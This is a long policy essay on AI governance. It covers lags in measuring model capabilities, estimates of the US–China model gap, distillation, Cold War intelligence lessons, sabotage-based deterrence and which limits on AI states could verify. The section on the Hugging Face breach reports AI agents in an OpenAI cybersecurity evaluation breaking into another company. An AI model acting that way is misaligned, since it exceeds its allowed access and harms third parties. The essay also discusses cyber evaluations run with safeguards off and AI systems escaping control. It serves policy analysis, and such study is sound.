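AISI already uses such guesses for most of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking problems. In November 2025 it estimated from this suite that the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. The UK government published that figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. When it published the new estimate in May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded both trends.

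A doubling time of eight months means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. Anyone who used the December announcement to plan a year ahead was therefore assuming about half the growth that AISI expected two months later.

The new figure is also uncertain, because only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Still, the pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with help from ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both organisations found much faster growth than the government had publicised.

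The Zero Energy result followed on 1 December 2026, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. These results do not show that customers could have broken into a well-defended company during those three months, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching. Help Net Security also reports that a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended.

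### A laboratory trial overtaken by newer models

Experiments with people are even slower. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

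The main outcome was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have slightly hindered people or helped them a good deal.

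So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A null result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, although it counts against a very large effect.

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Most participants' work had involved models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of publication. We can't use the formula to estimate how much more the newer models would help in a laboratory, because its doubling times come from software tasks. Only another trial could measure that, and its results would probably also cover models that developers had since replaced.

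According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, before this evidence was available, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The British government announced in December 2025 that AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. That claim may rest on different tasks and need not contradict the trial, but an official who read both within three months would have had trouble deciding how worried to be.

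### The Hugging Face breach

Developers usually test an AI system before releasing it, but in July 2026 an evaluation itself caused harm. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published an independent investigation on 26 August.

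OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own test, and outsiders waited more than six weeks for an independent account. The harm came before the test had produced a result, so no government measure that depended on the result could have prevented it. For capabilities like these, a government would need rules for how developers run the tests, as well as for what happens afterwards.

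### When the laws take effect

Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared 11 months after the Act became law and was saturated the month after enforcement began. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Treaties between states usually take even longer.

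These dates are less of a problem than they seem for laws that require developers to test their models and manage the risks. Such laws don't depend on any particular test result, so they can still apply to models that nobody foresaw. Rules that contain a fixed technical number become outdated sooner, as Bengio and colleagues note of thresholds based on training compute.

Governments also have quicker tools than legislation, such as advice, which is fast because it isn't binding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice alongside AISI's Zero Energy result, telling organisations among other things to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a senior official at the centre acknowledging that none of it was new.

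### The argument that policy comes too late

These delays support a broader argument, which has four steps:

1. Some AI capabilities could allow serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Governments restrict a capability only after a test has shown that it exists or is close.
3. The time between that warning and the first possible harm may be shorter than the measurement lag.
4. Restrictions that wait for the test may therefore arrive after the harm.

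The argument is valid, so its strength depends on its premises. Irreversible harm is most plausible when a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can still withdraw it, so a late restriction would prevent at least some of the harm.

Suppose, as a simple case, that harm becomes possible at some level of a measured quantity that doubles every *D* months, and that a government sets its alarm at 1/*k* of that level. The government then has *D* × log₂ *k* months of warning. If the alarm is at a quarter of the dangerous level, the warning time is two doublings. That is 16 months using AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, which is enough for a government with a 12-month lag. Using the February 2026 estimate, it is 9.4 months, which is too short. To get 12 months of warning,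 the government would have to lower the alarm to about a sixth of the dangerous level.

This calculation assumes steady growth and a known danger level. Growth may not be steady, and the Hong trial shows how hard it is to say which test score corresponds to real danger. The argument therefore shows that policy can come too late under ordinary assumptions about delay, but not that any particular disaster will happen before policy arrives.

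Governments still have a reason to wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early on thin evidence may produce ineffective or even harmful policies, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society exposed. An alarm set at a sixth of the dangerous level would go off for many systems that never cause trouble. If progress then slowed, the government would have imposed burdens for nothing, and people might ignore its next warning.

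The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma arises because a technology becomes entrenched, whereas the evidence dilemma would exist even if nobody depended on AI, because harm might come before the evidence. AI raises both problems, since almost a billion people were using general-purpose systems in their daily lives by early 2026. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard, letting a developer offer a model through its own servers is safer than letting it publish the weights.

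### Acting before there is proof

Governments can act before a test has shown the danger, by extrapolating from earlier results. The argument that measurement may come too late is therefore weakest where it assumes that they act only afterward. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A government could plan around this steady trend without waiting for each new result.

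But a steady index doesn't show when a specific dangerous skill will appear, and trends can change. According to Epoch, progress became about 90% faster after April 2024, which a forecaster working from earlier data would have missed. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a small prediction market, gave only a 4% chance that the best result would reach 90% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September.

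Forecasts can also be too high. Before the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the main tasks, about five times the actual share. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and everyday use inside a company shows typical performance more than the most a system can do. Still, the choice of forecast would greatly change a government's value of *D*, and therefore where it set its alarm.

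Another way to act early is to agree on the response before the evidence comes in. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain capability. This removes most of the deciding stage from the lag. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks include such commitments.

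OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample to the argument that measurement may come too late, because the restrictions came before release. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began the wider release, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the Critical threshold, so it did not have to wait for proof of danger.

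It was also a company's decision about its own product, which the company could reverse. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the commitment no longer held when rivals were close, which is when the pressure to skip precautions is strongest. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and they note that there are no standardised outside audits of the current ones.

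A government can make an early threshold more durable by writing it into law, but it faces the same competitive pressure from other countries. For models built at home, it can prepare its tests, secure access and decide its response in advance. But it may never get access to a rival country's models, in which case it has to judge their capabilities from what it can observe from outside.

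## Judging another country's AI from outside

A government that cannot enter a rival country's laboratories can still test the models that country's companies release, estimate how many chips they have, read their papers and job advertisements, and spy on them. Most of what it learns this way concerns commercial AI. Military systems and unreleased models may matter more, but they are much harder to observe.

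### What each source of information shows

Outsiders can judge a model best when its weights are published. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of China's leading AI companies let anyone download their best models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run models from two of them, DeepSeek and Z.ai, on its own cloud servers, so neither company could give the testers a weaker version.

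The developer still decides what to publish and when. Suppose Chinese models match American ones *R* months after the American release, and that Chinese and American companies hold finished models back for *c* and *a* months. The lag between the dates on which the two sides finished comparable models is then

*R* − *c* + *a*.

If the gap between public releases, *R*, is six months, and Chinese companies wait one month before releasing a model while American companies wait four, the true lag is nine months. If the waiting times are reversed, the lag is three months. This comparison leaves out military models that are never released.

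Chip counts show how much AI a country could train and run. An article by The Economist in the Hindustan Times, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (September 2026), cites an unattributed estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. 80,000 Hours puts America's computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Such figures depend on how the estimator compares different chips and whether the count includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

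A national total also doesn't show how a country divides its chips among projects. If China put half of its computing into one project, while the largest American project had a fifth of the American total, a seven-to-one American advantage in total computing would shrink to 2.8 to one between those two projects. A chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for either, and it may miss data centres that nobody has found.

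Publications help outsiders estimate how a developer trained a model. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and rates that figure "likely". It lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, about 11 times as much, but rates that figure "speculative". Outsiders would lose much of this advantage if Chinese companies published less. Job advertisements and researchers' moves can reveal that a company is starting work in a new field, but not whether the work succeeds. A secret programme can also recruit privately.

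Espionage is the main way to learn about unreleased and military systems. A spy might obtain internal test results or even the weights. But sources can be out of date or planted by the rival, and a government that shows its evidence may expose its sources. Sometimes a rival's own users give information away. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that people in China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into its Claude model, according to the Hindustan Times. Outsiders can learn something from this about what Chinese military users wanted from AI, but little about what their own systems can do.

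### Estimates of the gap between the United States and China

Most estimates express the gap as how long ago the best American models performed as well as a Chinese model does now. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, whose weights are private. This roughly measures the national gap because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. The table compares Epoch AI's result with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a later finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

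| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

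The measured gap between countries depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, five months behind on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and about eight months behind on CAISI's wider set of tests.

CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

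*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fits these values to the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

That average combines very different results. DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI has not published PortBench, so developers can't train on it or select it to make their models look better. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

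*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. But it warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers use an outside company that runs the open model badly. This is less likely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models itself and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores.

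The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch instead requires its best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap in Epoch's index was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress, since the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

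AISI's range has another cause, which is that its two kinds of test gave different results. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests.

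### Gaps in scores and gaps in time

People can describe the gap in ways that sound quite different, even when they use the same data. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after that model's release. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model already scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago a closed model had reached 51, not how long Chinese developers will need to reach 60.

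A gap in scores can also look small because a test has little room left at the top. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. That 2.3-point gap cannot easily be converted into months of lead.

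Leaderboards can measure something different from what government evaluations test. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026. Arena asks users which model's output they prefer. That same month, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as well behind frontier US models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

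Governments and newspapers have reasons to prefer one measure over another. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a gap of around 3%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap is widening by CAISI's measure but holding fairly steady on an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis. AISI found it narrowing on hacking tasks.

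CAISI's possible bias doesn't fully explain its results. It committed to its set of tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, and its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's lower figure. Together, the independent tests support a lag of about four to eight months for released models. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the leading models can complete tasks two to four times as long as the lagging models can.

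### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model can then gain some of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to discover the methods used to build the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of systematically taking data from American rivals, and said Beijing probably knew. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is normal practice in the industry, and warned that China would retaliate if Washington punished the labs. The Hindustan Times, which reported the exchange, adds that two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese labs had routed users to Claude and kept the conversations as training data.

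Distillation makes a test score harder to interpret. The score is still relevant to present danger, because an attacker can use a skill regardless of how the model learned it. But it is weaker evidence of whether the developer could match or overtake its rivals alone. Two labs could both have models six months behind the frontier, one through its own research and the other by copying, and only the lab that copied would fall back if American companies cut off access. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

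Copying may also produce uneven ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak result on cyberattacks. This could be because the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from. A lab that used distillation to do well on popular tests could then look closer to the frontier than it was. Testers can't easily tell how much of a score comes from copying, because honest training on public text that contains AI-written answers may leave similar traces.

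### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The United States once greatly overestimated a rival's strength in a technology it could barely observe. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies then had to predict how many missiles it would deploy, and their declassified National Intelligence Estimates record the results:

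- In December 1957, *The Soviet ICBM Program* expected up to 10 prototype missiles to be operational at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959.
- In August 1958, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.
- In February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.
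- In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the actual number of launchers at 10 to 25.

The 1960 projection was about 6 to 20 times the 1961 estimate, and historians have since put the true number even lower, at about four. Politicians including John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead.

Analysts had evidence that Soviet industry could build hundreds of missiles, but little evidence of whether it was doing so. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, but his government built few of the first, cumbersome type. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Analysts corrected their estimates after reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. Even then, the US Air Force, which had an interest in a larger American missile force, dissented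 from the September 1961 estimate and put the number of Soviet missiles at about 50.

Outside estimates can overstate a country's AI capabilities when they infer a secret programme from the number of chips it owns. A photograph can show how many missile launchers stand at a site, but it cannot show what an AI model can do. Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

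### Why governments plan for the worst

Robert McNamara, who became US defence secretary in 1961, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that his department had had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a massive build-up, but couldn't rule one out. It therefore prepared for the worst plausible case and expanded its own missile forces. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

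Panda and McKeon see the same pressure in AI. The greater a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to ignore unlikely worst cases when they plan. In an invented example, an analyst gives an 80% chance that her country leads by six months, a 15% chance that the two sides are level, and a 5% chance that the rival is secretly six months ahead. The expected lead is 4.5 months, but a government that plans for the worst case will act as though it were six months behind. If the rival reasons the same way, both will race to catch up, even though at most one of them can be behind.

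Better measurement may not be enough to reassure a government about a rival's AI. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still fear that China has a secret advantage. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make it safe to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. More accurate estimates would help only a government that had decided how large a lead was enough.

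### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without an agreement. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A state that gained far more capable AI than its rivals might dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
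2. Rivals can see a bid for such dominance in time to act.
3. They can disable the project by tampering with its training, attacking its power or cooling, or in the extreme bombing its data centres.
4. Since each state expects rivals to do this, none will make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. They are especially concerned about a project in which AI systems do AI research and improve their successors with little human involvement.

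The argument depends heavily on the second step. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to happen before the bid succeeds. In that time, a rival must notice the project, recognise its purpose, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage. If the bid consisted of a 97-day training run, like the one in the earlier example, and the rival needed 60 days to notice it and 30 to confirm its purpose and decide what to do, it would have a week left to act.

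This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, and a breakthrough in algorithms might leave little for outsiders to see. More intensive spying could itself increase tensions. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI objects that automated AI research is too vague and too late a trigger for threats of sabotage, and argues for an earlier, clearer limit. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence and question whether attacks could reliably stop a rival's programme.

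False alarms are dangerous too, since a rival may attack a harmless project. If 5% of large AI projects were bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly flagged 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about 32% of the flagged projects would be real bids.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence can work without perfect observation, because spies can learn a great deal from inside AI companies, and that states can make the limits clearer over time. This argument is reasonable for a project that needs thousands of staff and a conspicuous new data centre. It is less convincing for one that a small group runs on computers already used for other work, and it becomes weaker as companies improve their security against theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends greater transparency between rivals,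 including AI-assisted inspections, which would need the rival's consent.

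## Which limits on AI could be checked at all

Even if a rival agrees to inspections, the two governments still have to choose a rule that inspectors can check. Four tests help to sort the candidates:

- Observation: can outsiders see the thing that the rule regulates?
- Distinction: can they tell the forbidden version from the permitted one?
- Relevance: if everyone obeyed the rule, would the danger be much smaller?
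- Timing: would outsiders notice a breach and respond within the breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it decides to break the rule, to gain a decisive result?

Without the relevance test, the best rule would be the one that is easiest to verify. For example, a limit on the number of windows in a data centre would be easy to verify but would not make anyone safer.

For a limit on AI to work, the time between inspections plus the time governments need to respond must be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to go from the limit to a dangerous system. If inspectors visit every four months and governments need three months to respond, a violator may have seven months before anyone stops it, so the limit fails if breakout takes six. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes building this test into the rule. A pause on AI development would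 set its threshold by how long a skilled team starting at that threshold would need to reach a dangerous system, instead of by a fixed number of chips or operations.

### Telling the forbidden from the permitted

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined the distinction test in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They call a technology distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert the civilian version to military use.

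Rockets show how much it matters whether countries can tell military technology from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

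Vaynman and Volpe's other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology gives away more secrets. They find a "dead zone" in which almost every attempt at arms control has failed, where a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. They expect AI to fall into this zone, because whatever marks an AI system as military is likely to be hidden in its code.

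Their prediction is strongest for AI in weapons. It is weaker for limits on chips, because their study left out components such as microprocessors and the means of producing them. They do note that most of the excluded technologies would be widely used, with military uses hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and that no international agreement has limited them. But a rule on AI doesn't have to make that distinction. A cap on training compute, for instance, forbids any run above a certain size, whoever carries it out. Inspectors would then have to tell large runs from small ones, and training from inference.

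### Six candidate limits

A cap on capability, such as a ban on models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, targets the danger directly. But the weights of a dangerous model look like those of a harmless one, and a state hiding a capability can make its model fail tests for it.

A duty to test before release is easier to check in one respect, because releases are public. If a company launched a model without the required test report, other countries would know that day. But they would not learn of a model that a government used only in secret, and they might struggle to tell from the reports whether a test was careful. If the developer has published the weights, even prompt detection comes too late to stop the model from spreading.

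A limit on chip production applies to a small number of very large factories, but it restricts a hospital's AI as much as an army's and leaves existing chips in use.

| Limit | Observation | Distinction | Relevance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability | Poor: only through tests | Poor: models can hide skills | High | Poor |
| Cap on training compute | Good at known sites | Fair: training can resemble inference | Moderate, and falling | Good for very large runs |
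| Duty to test before release | Good for public models, poor for secret ones | Fair: weak tests can look sound | Moderate | Poor once weights are public |
| Limit on chip production | Good | Good for a total ban, fair for a ban on some designs | Low to moderate | Good for new chips |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Good for the weapon, poor for its software | Poor | High | Poor |
| Promise of human control | Poor | Poor | High | Poor: evidence comes after use |

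These ratings are rough judgments, but the limits that are easiest to check tend to apply to things furthest from the danger. Nuclear inspectors can count the warheads themselves. In AI, the dangerous thing is software, and inspectors can count only what people use to make it, such as chips. For a chip to contribute to harm, someone must use it to train a model, the model must have a harmful capability, and somebody must decide to use that capability. A limit on chips therefore restricts many harmless uses and may miss some harmful ones.

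Ranking limits by political feasibility gives a different order. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ranked possible agreements with rival powers. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. That ban would also be one of the hardest to verify, because any violation would take place inside a state's own weapons programme.

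### How a cap on training compute erodes

A compute cap becomes less relevant every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose they become *g* times as efficient each year. A capability that needed *C*₀ operations when the cap took effect will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

operations *t* years later. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a threefold gain each year, what first took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two years. With a sixfold gain it takes 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

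| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If inspectors lowered the cap to match these gains, they would have less time to catch a breach. The 10,000-chip site in the earlier example would need about 289 days for 10²⁶ operations, 32 days for 1.1 × 10²⁵, and 8 days for 2.8 × 10²⁴.

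The true rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which puts the sixfold rate slightly above the top of the range. They measured how well models predict text, and dangerous skills may not improve at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain depends on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far less. If so, a cheat with a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the formula suggests.

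Improvements made after the initial training weaken the cap further. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques, including better prompts, software tools and further training on selected examples. Most improved results on the relevant benchmark by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Added to two years of threefold gains, a technique worth a factor of five would reduce the 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to 2.2 × 10²⁴. The factors don't always multiply this way, because developers may already be using some of the techniques. A treaty could count further training towards the cap, but it couldn't easily count software scaffolding that somebody writes a year later.

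One response is to slow the gains. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The cap on training might slow research by itself, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. But research is much harder to observe than a data centre, and some of it takes only a few people and a modest number of chips.

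Governments could also keep lowering the cap, but this works only while the forbidden runs are large enough to find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing a paper on ways to verify AI agreements, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which nobody can police training runs. A cluster of 100 chips, which inspectors might be unable to find, could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in three months. If the forbidden capability takes 10²⁶ operations at first and the requirement falls threefold each year, such a cluster could reach it in a little over five years. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, it would take a little over three. On these assumptions, a compute cap would delay the capability by several years, which could still be valuable if governments used the time to prepare.

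### Chips that run models but cannot train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a limit called a "hardwired pause", largely because states could check it. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to the magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training.

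The design relies on training needing arithmetic that inference does not. Both run text forward through the model, but training also works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward part accounts for about four of the six training operations per weight and token, and a designer can leave out or restrict what it requires. A stricter design builds the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits. Three of the researchers point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips already exist but have had limited appeal because developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that drawback.

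Inference-only chips would move the distinction test from the data centre to the factory. Inspectors have to keep checking what ordinary chips are doing, but for inference-only chips they would check what the chip is able to do, which would not change after they left. The factories are also easy to watch. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

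Large training runs also take a long time. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He argues that a state could hardly do this while pretending to use the chips for something else.

Engineers have not yet shown that inference-only chips would resist conversion to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates manufacturing such chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but says buyers could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and some training methods use only forward passes, as inference does, though these methods are far less efficient today. A state with a strong reason to cheat would assign its best engineers to converting the chips. *Hardware-Level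 Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says engineers have largely not examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

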